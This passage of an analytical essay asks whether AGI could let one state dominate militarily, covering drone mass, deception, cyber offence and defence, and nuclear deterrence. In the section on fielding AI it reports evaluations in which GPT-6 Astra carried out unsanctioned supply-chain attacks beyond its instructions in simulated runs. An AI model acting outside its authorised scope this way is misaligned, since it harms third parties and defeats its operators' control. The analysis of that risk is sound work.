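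As with Kokotajlo's estimate, the size of the gap depends largely on whether copying would speed up along with invention. If research ran ten times faster but a rival still needed three years to copy a new weapon, the gap would be 30 years of progress at the old rate. If copying also ran ten times faster, the gap would be only three years. No state in history has been able to invent ten times faster while its rivals still copied at the old speed. A state with AGI might do so for a time if its rivals had no comparable AI.

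The leader would also have to decide which inventions to build. If a new generation of weapons appeared every year and a force took three years to build one and learn to use it, its weapons would by then be two or three generations out of date. A rival that skipped those generations and bought the next could gain on the leader, as Germany did after 1906.

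## What is AI changing in conventional and cyber warfare?

Armed forces already use AI, so evidence about its military value comes from current wars and tests as well as history. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They ask which side of each would gain if human brainpower were no longer scarce. Their assessment, which they call preliminary, matters for the balance of power because a change that helped cheap weapons, hidden forces or defenders would make it harder for one state to dominate the others.

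### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has preferred a few excellent weapons to many cheap ones. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to make large numbers of cheap weapons better value, and they explain why with a formula from the First World War. Under Lanchester's square law, the fighting strength of a force is

quality × number²,

where quality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

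ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the report's example of 300 advanced robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, against 950 of those drones. Each side's strength is its lethality times the square of its numbers, so the fighters have 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500. If both sides fight to the end, the drones win with about 300 left. Burdette and colleagues think a ninefold advantage is about the most any side could achieve against a capable opponent. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 propeller fighter in 1945, and three times as many P-51s would have offset it.

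In the past, the side that relied on outnumbering its enemy usually had to spend more in total. A robotic aircraft needs no pilot, ejection seat or life support, and it can sit in storage for years like a missile. A Chinese J-20 fighter would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental American XQ-58. A country could buy 1,410 of these robotic aircraft for the price of 300 J-20s, and each J-20 would have to be 22 times as lethal to make up for the difference in numbers.

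The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. If the fighting breaks up into separate duels, strength is quality × number. The 300 fighters would then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950 and would win easily. Expensive weapons would also do better if they could destroy many drones with one shot, or if the fighting took place beyond the drones' range. Buyers could also lose the drones' price advantage by adding features until each drone cost as much as the aircraft it was meant to replace.

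If quantity becomes more important in warfare, a state with the best AI but few factories could lose to one with adequate AI and many factories. That possibility weakens the case that whoever builds AGI first will dominate.

### Hiding against finding

AI helps militaries find enemy forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can, but it can also help them hide their own. Burdette and colleagues imagine software that moves decoys, generates fake radio traffic and times troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. It could even reveal a few real units to make the false ones more convincing. Famous deceptions, such as the phantom armies the Allies invented before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, and AI could make such operations routine.

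Suppose an army has 50 air-defence launchers and 450 decoys, and its enemy has 100 missiles that never miss. If the enemy cannot tell launchers from decoys, it destroys 10 launchers on average. If better sensors rule out 90% of the decoys, only 95 possible targets remain, and the enemy can destroy all 50 launchers. Decoys therefore lose their value suddenly once they stop being convincing. The side searching for targets would gain a lasting advantage if sensors became so cheap and varied that a decoy had to imitate a real launcher's appearance, heat, radar signature and radio signals at the same time.

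The difficulty of combining data from many sensors may also give hiders some protection. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are more than two million trillion ways to match the detections. But approximate answers are often good enough to aim a missile. Missing information is a more serious obstacle, since no AI can pick out a tank in a shed with sensors that cannot see inside. The same limit applies to an attacker looking for nuclear submarines and mobile missiles.

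A hider can also corrupt the data that its rival's AI learns from or analyses. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that such a system becomes both more useful and more exposed as it holds more data.

### Central or local command

Burdette and colleagues expect armed forces to keep mission command, under which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them, even though AI might let one headquarters direct every unit or let every drone decide for itself. According to ScienceBlog, their reason is that headquarters lacks information more than it lacks thinking power. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. AI helps both use what they know, but someone still has to send that knowledge from one to the other.

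Fast, secure communications would favour central control, while heavy jamming would force units to decide for themselves. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that when both sides have AI-equipped forces, winning requires dominating the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries their radio, radar and data links.

CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) examines how people will keep control of fighting at machine speed. An officer who needs 30 seconds to approve each shot can approve only four if 100 drones arrive within two minutes. The alternative is to give the machines a general rule in advance and accept some mistakes. Either way, mission command favours armed forces whose senior officers already trust their juniors, and a better AI model does not create that trust.

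### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Attackers have an advantage in cyberspace today because they need only one flaw, whereas a defender has to protect everything. Suppose a network runs 500 programs, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. The chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If AI helped programmers reduce the risk to 0.1 percent per program, the chance of at least one flaw would fall to 39 percent. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help defenders in the long run mainly by removing flaws before anyone installs the software. Homeland Security News Wire's summary of their report adds that attackers will always be able to get into some networks. AI security software also gives them a new target, because anyone who took over a program that guards a whole network could control the network.

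The advantage may shift from attacker to defender as AI improves. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to show that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When armies are small, the defender leaves gaps along its border, and a growing attacker can push through them. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

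Software flaws follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. Each side has a probability *p* of finding any particular flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can get in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
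|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI raised the share of software flaws each side could find from 1 percent to 50 percent, attackers would gain enormously. Any further improvement would help defenders, provided they installed the patches. If a defender found 99 percent of the flaws but fixed only half of those in time, an equally good attacker would almost certainly get in. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders must keep searching.

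The table gives both sides equally good AI, but a leader in AI would have the advantage in both attacking and defending. If the leader found 90 percent of flaws and its rival found 10 percent, the leader could almost always get into the rival's program, while the rival could get into the leader's only about 10 percent of the time. In his ChinaTalk interview, Danzig called the first-mover advantage in cyber "significant but perishable". A state that moved first could repair its own systems before anyone attacked them and plant backdoors in a rival's. The backdoors might outlast its lead in AI, but they would work only until the rival found them.

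### What the cyber tests of 2026 found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the best public evidence on how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that models try to break into without human help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the ranges AISI was using at the time.

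By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than the earlier company network and no planted way in. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Simulated target | Model | Successes |
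|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The cost also fell quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. At the lower price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which is trivial for a government.

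The number of runs is small. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, and the difference between six and three successes out of ten could easily be chance. But the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is too large to be luck.

A bigger uncertainty is how closely a simulated network resembles a real one. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, cloud services or real users, and an error in its setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than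 the simulated one and advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

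OpenAI's own assessment supports the same conclusion. *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI may want to advertise what its product can do, but the classification also led it to restrict access to the model's full cyber abilities. AISI's tests are better evidence because AISI does not sell the model.

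Breaking into one network is still very different from crippling a country. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks AI could change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts, and the range results support him on that point. But suppose an attacker had an 80 percent chance of disabling each of 50 independently defended military networks. It would disable 40 on average, which could do terrible damage, but it would have only about a one in 70,000 chance of disabling all 50. The victim would also start repairing its systems and might retaliate with missiles. The attacker's odds would be much better if many of the networks ran the same software, because a single flaw could open them all.

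### AI in Ukraine and Iran

One well-documented use of AI in Ukraine is guiding drones in the last part of their flight. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who visited the country in 2024, explained in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people flew most of the drones by remote control, so the drones depended completely on their radio links. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones that can lock onto a target themselves, which makes them harder to jam. The advantage is limited, since a person can still choose the target and an enemy can still shoot the drone down. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming without any AI.

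Claims about AI's role in the 2026 conflict with Iran are harder to check. Official American positions show how much Washington values military AI, but not what AI did there. CNAS reports that the Department of War believes it must have the most capable AI models without their makers' restrictions, which led to a public dispute with Anthropic. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* adds that both congressional armed services committees put instructions to adopt commercial AI in their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

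The more specific claims come from commentators and the press. Homeland Security News Wire states that during the conflict American forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps analyse intelligence data, in targeting decisions. It also repeats reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. It gives no official confirmation. Segal, who reported that Claude supported American operations in Iran, is an analyst, not an official source.

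Even if all these claims are true, they show only that commanders used AI. To measure how much it helped, someone would have to compare the same staff's work with and without it, looking at the number of correct targets, the time taken and the civilian casualties. If the reports about Iran are true, a much weaker state was able to use commercial AI to look for American bases, so the United States does not have a monopoly on the military benefits of its own companies' models.

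### From a capable model to a fielded force

The slowest part of an armed force limits how quickly it gains from AI. Suppose AI lets an air force with 3,000 guided missiles find 1,000 targets a day instead of 100. If it fires one missile at each target, it runs out in three days instead of 30. It could choose better targets, which might matter a great deal, but it couldn't destroy more targets in total until factories made more missiles.

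Procurement is slow too. Danzig told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon does not need a wake-up call about AI but needs "to get out of bed". He thinks its rigid structure gives too little weight to fields such as cyber and AI. Burdette and colleagues consider organisation as much of a challenge as technology, since the American armed forces would have to accept losing large numbers of drones and take deception seriously. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI's military effect could stay limited in the near term without careful thought about how to use it.

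Soldiers also have to learn to work with AI systems. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, describes how members of the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by outline and walk, and how good staff officers learn what their commander wants. People build this familiarity through long practice together. It could be harder to build with an AI system that changes every few months, even if each version is better than the last.

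Military AI also needs reliable data, and commanders need to know when to trust it. According to Homeland Security News Wire, which again gives no official source, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Errors of this kind are likely when analysts are looking for something rare. If one ship in 1,000 carries forbidden cargo and the system classifies 99 percent of ships correctly, then out of 10,000 ships it would flag about 10 that carry forbidden cargo and 100 that don't, so about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong.

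An enemy could cause such errors on purpose. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines how attacks on military AI could affect trust, escalation and a state's ability to tell who was responsible. The Atlantic Council doubts that military AI creates fundamentally new kinds of weakness, but expects it to create more opportunities for misperception and miscalculation.

AI systems may also do things that nobody asked for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation run without the classifiers designed to block unauthorised activity. The model carried out attacks outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that this happened in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every action was simulated, and the classifiers might have blocked some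 of them. Still, a commander who wanted to attack one military network would have good reason to hesitate before using a model that might also attack others, especially a neutral country's.

AGI could plausibly remove many of these obstacles itself, for example by checking data for signs of tampering and finding delays in procurement. It would help less with trust, because commanders could not rely on its assurance that it was safe to use.

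### The United States and China

In July, Brookings asked three experts about the military balance between the United States and China for *Who holds the advantage?* (2026). According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of their views, *Who Holds the Advantage?*, which country has the advantage depends on the type of conflict and where it takes place. The United States leads in global logistics, overseas bases and naval operations far from home, and has long experience of working with allies. China has spent two decades expanding and modernising its forces.

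Distance matters most around Taiwan. When China fired missiles near the island in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carriers, and China backed down. China has since deployed DF-21 and DF-26 missiles that could sink carriers close to its coast. The balance there has shifted far towards China, mostly because of missiles and ships it built before the current generation of AI existed.

AI has probably changed the overall balance very little so far, since it has not yet given either country many more ships, missiles or trained crews. Cyber is the most likely exception, because American companies made all the models in AISI's range results above. But AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the test does not show how far behind the best Chinese models are. Each country also has a vast amount of old software to repair, and both could be more vulnerable for a while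 even if one had much better AI.

Over the next few years, the shift to cheap weapons could help China more than the United States. China has the larger manufacturing base, and a war over Taiwan would take place within reach of its shorter-range drones. Taiwan could also use cheap drones against an invasion fleet, which would have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water. Burdette and colleagues advise the United States not to plan on having "an unassailable AI first-mover advantage", and to invest instead in mass and deception, which would still be useful if China's AI became just as good.

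## Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state with far better drones, hackers and factories than its rivals could have subnuclear dominance, but a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy its cities. To dominate that rival too, the state would have to take away its ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. They add that capabilities would have to improve very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it.

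An attacker could try to find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down its missiles, or disable the system that carries the order to fire. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would make none of these methods reliable against a state that had prepared for them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took a similar view in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but were less confident about what would happen if AI advanced extremely fast. Pimpale (2026) makes the best recent case for the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment so cheap that a disarming strike would become realistic.

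### Silos and accuracy

Missiles in silos are the easiest nuclear weapons to attack, because they cannot move and their locations are known. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that such attacks are becoming easier. In 2006 they warned that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they renewed the warning in 2023.

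Modest improvements in accuracy make a big difference. Suppose an explosion destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *E* of their targets. One warhead's chance of destroying a silo is then roughly

1 − (1/2)^(*R*²/*E*²).

If a warhead's radius of destruction (*R*) equals its typical miss distance (*E*), it has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Halving the miss distance raises the chance to 94 percent. Better accuracy also allows smaller bombs. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of explosive power, so a warhead that lands ten times closer needs only a thousandth of the power.

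Pimpale cites Lieber and Press's 2017 finding that modern missiles are far more precise than Cold War ones. He expects that if missiles typically missed by only a few metres, very small warheads could destroy a rival's nuclear forces with little fallout, killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might then be less reluctant to order such an attack.

The threat that accurate missiles pose to silos is the best-supported part of the case against secure retaliation, and it does not require AGI. But accuracy does not help against a submarine or missile truck that the attacker cannot find. The defender could also launch its silo-based missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads landed. Pimpale points out that missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave the defender very little time to launch.

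### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to destroy every target at almost the same time. If the attacker has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each of *n* targets, its chance of destroying them all is *pⁿ*.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
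| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

An attacker with a 98 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets would miss two on average, and would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Firing several weapons at each target improves the odds if the weapons fail independently. If each weapon works 90 percent of the time, two give a 99 percent chance of destroying the target, and three give 99.9 percent. But extra weapons don't help if the attacker has aimed them all at a decoy or an empty patch of sea.

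Real failures would often have a shared cause, such as a fault in the software that combines data from different sensors. In the extreme case, there is a 98 percent chance that every strike succeeds and a 2 percent chance that every strike fails. The chance of destroying any particular target is still 98 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 13 percent to 98 percent. If the strikes fail, the attacker faces retaliation from the rival's entire arsenal. Shared causes of failure also limit what better weapons can achieve. If there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has fooled the targeting system, the attacker can't be more than 90 percent sure of success, however good its missiles are.

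Even one surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack, according to Winter-Levy, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike when one successful retaliation could do intolerable harm. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 300 weapons would leave 15, and the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, summarises her guests as saying that even a strike this successful would not change the geopolitical stakes.

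American governments have long taken a different view, which nuclear strategists call damage limitation. On this view, losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20, so a country benefits from being able to destroy most of a rival's weapons. How persuasive this is depends on what leaders expect to happen if they do not attack. A president who was certain that 300 warheads were about to arrive might well prefer to face 15, but in peacetime the choice would be between 15 nuclear explosions and none.

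### Finding submarines

An attacker trying to find submarines has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far in it. Winter-Levy says modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface, and guide large numbers of underwater drones.

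Physics limits what better software could add to submarine detection. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. Covering all 360 million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 100 million sensors with a range of one kilometre, or more than a million with a range of ten. A navy that already knew roughly where a submarine was could search a much smaller area, but some sensors might have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

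Pimpale proposes searching from space with radar and lidar, which measures reflected pulses of light. He says radar can detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions and that, in clear weather, lidar could find even stationary ones down to 200 metres. Lidar's reach also depends on how clear the water is. If seawater absorbs half the light every 25 metres, about one part in 65,000 survives the 400-metre trip down and back. If it absorbs half every five metres, a typical one-joule pulse would return no light, so an AGI would have nothing to analyse. A submarine could therefore hide by going deeper or into murkier water. Pimpale accepts that satellites would find submarines only occasionally and that the attacker would need drones to follow them.

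Navies can also protect their submarines by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and Russia and China can keep theirs in defended waters close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected in the ocean could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. But the Cold War shows that a navy can be vulnerable without fully realising it. Winter-Levy also cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the United States became surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even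 so, the United States was never able to carry out a disarming strike.

The most worrying possibility is that sensors will improve faster than navies can replace their submarines. Pruet and colleagues imagine a case in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. At that rate, the 20 years in Stefanick's forecast would shrink to two.

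Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. They report that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Faster research might also show that the remaining obstacles are physical. Still, the example gives good reason to doubt that defenders will always have time to adapt, because a navy may need decades to replace a submarine's hull, even though it can change the submarine's route in a day.

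### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move around and hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. To destroy them all, an attacker has to know where each truck will be when the attacking warheads arrive. AI is much better suited to finding trucks in satellite pictures than to finding submarines. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. China parades some of its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries pictures to train their AI systems on.

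An attacker could destroy a missile truck without knowing its exact position by bombarding the whole area where it might be. If the truck can travel in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour, after half an hour it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead could destroy launchers across 30 square kilometres, the attacker would need more than 90 warheads for one truck. With a delay of ten minutes, it would need about ten. If satellites watched the truck continuously and a missile could correct its course in flight, one or two might be enough.

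Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it can reach in a given time, so better engines help even against a very advanced AI. Lalwani describes a study by Thomas MacDonald that recommends other simple measures, such as decoys and netting over roads. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, although that would be very provocative.

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable to AI than submarines are. Improvements in finding launchers might also be hard to notice. If the United States used better software on data it already collects, China might see no new satellites or weapons and have no reason to change how it hides its launchers.

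### Missile defence

A defence against a large nuclear attack would have to track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them, usually in less than 30 minutes. The defending country would not know where the missiles would come from, and some of the objects would be decoys. Winter-Levy mentions a system discussed in the United States that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

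Missile defence looks more useful after a first strike has destroyed most of the rival's weapons. If five warheads survive and the defence has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, it has a 59 percent chance of stopping all five. But if one submarine survives and fires 100 warheads, about ten get through on average at the same interception rate, and the chance of stopping all 100 is less than one in 30,000.

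AI could predict the paths of missiles, tell warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But a rival could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the defender's training data, build more decoys, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Winter-Levy cites Laura Grego's research on this competition, and thinks most experts expect the attacker to keep the advantage.

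Countries could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a country could hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits, or smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields in 2025. A nuclear bomb is harder to hide and far more dangerous to lose, so Ukraine's operation suggests, but does not prove, that a country could smuggle one.

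Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender wins. A country might then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

His example makes interceptors 100 times cheaper, but he predicts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The defender would still spend more than the attacker if it had to use two interceptors per missile or wasted some on decoys. It would also need many more interceptors if they were in orbit, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. If one in 20 were within reach of a launch site, the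 defender would need 20,000 in orbit to have 1,000 available against a sudden attack from there.

Even a tenfold saving is ambitious if AI replaces only intellectual work, as Pimpale assumes. Research and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending at two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If both were free, the companies' products would be two to three times cheaper. To reach a tenfold saving, the cost of building and launching them would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some of that cost also pays for intellectual work, and suppliers' prices might fall too. Pimpale's example is a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing, which can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

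His argument also holds only if the rival goes without these savings for years. A country would need time to build and launch thousands of satellites or interceptors, and other countries could watch it do so. A rival a few months behind in AI would probably have cheaper missiles before the defence was ready.

### Disabling command and control

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect an attack, consult its leaders and send orders. AI could help find mobile command posts or break into the networks that connect them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken this part of nuclear deterrence, and the hardest to assess.

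GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's hardened simulated network makes a successful cyberattack on nuclear command networks more plausible. But these networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and an attacker may know too little about them to build a realistic simulation to practise on. Practising on the real network would be dangerous because the rival might detect the intrusion and think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

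Countries can physically separate important computers from outside networks (an "air gap"), use several communication systems with different software, and put command bunkers 700 metres underground. Weisiger argues that AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, though the Stuxnet malware did reach isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive. For radio messages, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random, secret and used only once, it is mathematically impossible for any intelligence to decipher the message without a copy of them. The enemy could still jam the signal or steal the codes.

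Cutting off communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter of last resort, which may tell the commander to fire back if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders.

Fearon expects most damage to command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a rival's warning system but could use AI to confuse or delay it. A 15-minute delay might be enough to hit missiles before they leave their silos, but it would do little to stop a submarine from retaliating days later.

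### Are there limits that no intelligence could overcome?

Fearon supports his objections with several general limits on intelligence, including the laws of physics and the missing information that keeps AGI from predicting a coin toss or a future war. A submarine captain could exploit this lack of information by rolling dice to choose a route. AGI also cannot remove all the difficulties of getting people with different aims to act together. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of several options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so even AGI could not find one. Arrow's theorem has little bearing on missile attacks, but the broader coordination problem matters to any plan that depends on thousands of people.

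Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist argues that combining sensor data well enough to find all of a rival's weapons may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. The same matching problem also helps ordinary forces hide, and the defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. An approximate answer may be good enough to find one launcher, but a disarming strike needs answers that are almost always right, so Geist's argument is more persuasive about nuclear deterrence than about ordinary warfare. It is weaker for a small arsenal. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have far fewer combinations to consider than one hunting hundreds of Russian or Chinese weapons. Physics and missing information would protect the British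 submarine more than computational complexity would.

Fearon's most practical objection is that nobody could test a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and AGI would have no comparable events from which to estimate the strike's chance of success. A proponent could reply that the attacker can test many parts of the strike. For example, it could spend several years predicting where the rival's submarines were and check some predictions when the submarines returned to port. That would be good evidence about tracking in peacetime but weaker evidence about war, when the rival might use decoys, routes and jammers it had kept secret. The attacker also could not rehearse destroying everything at once.

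Experts may still be wrong about what AGI could do, and Winter-Levy accepts that it might invent methods nobody can anticipate. Some limits are more vulnerable to this than others. The security of a properly used random code is a mathematical result, but the belief that submarines will stay hidden for 20 years is an engineering forecast that could fail much sooner. Still, it is hard to plan an attack confidently around an unknown method, and a leader might not trust an AI even when it was correct. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust a system that claimed to be completely certain where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

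If AI advanced very quickly, the outcome would depend on whether the leading country could use new capabilities before its rival adapted. Winter-Levy thinks a very fast advance could create dangerous periods of vulnerability. He also expects armed forces to take longer to test and adopt a new capability than AI takes to invent it, especially if a mistake could destroy their country. That delay would slow both the attacker and the defender's response.

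### The dangers of partial success

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike reliable. A country that expects fewer of its weapons to survive an attack has a reason to build more. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying all of them falls from 37 percent with 100 targets to 5 percent with 300. The defender feels safer with 300, but its rival faces a larger arsenal and may expand its own.

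Countries could also make their weapons harder to destroy before launch by dispersing them or preparing to launch on warning. Each measure has risks. Winter-Levy notes that trucks carrying weapons have more accidents when they drive faster. A government that fears interference with its communications might use them less or let junior commanders decide when to fire. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which presents an analysis by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, adds that such a government might require fewer steps to launch a counterattack.

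Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake each time. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 5 percent. If shorter warning times raised the chance per alarm to 5 percent, the 50-year chance would be about 23 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a policy meant to preserve deterrence could make accidental war much more likely.

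Keeping people involved in launch decisions would help only if they had time to think and could check the machines' output. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human involvement necessary but insufficient, and points out that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or means of enforcing it.

Fearon doubts that a modest improvement in first-strike ability would lead a government to plan an attack in peacetime. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A state that expected to lose its deterrent could also be tempted to act before the shift in power was complete. As Pimpale observes, satellite and interceptor projects could affect policy before they were finished, and leaders' fears about their deterrents could matter even if the projects never worked.

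### What nuclear weapons deter

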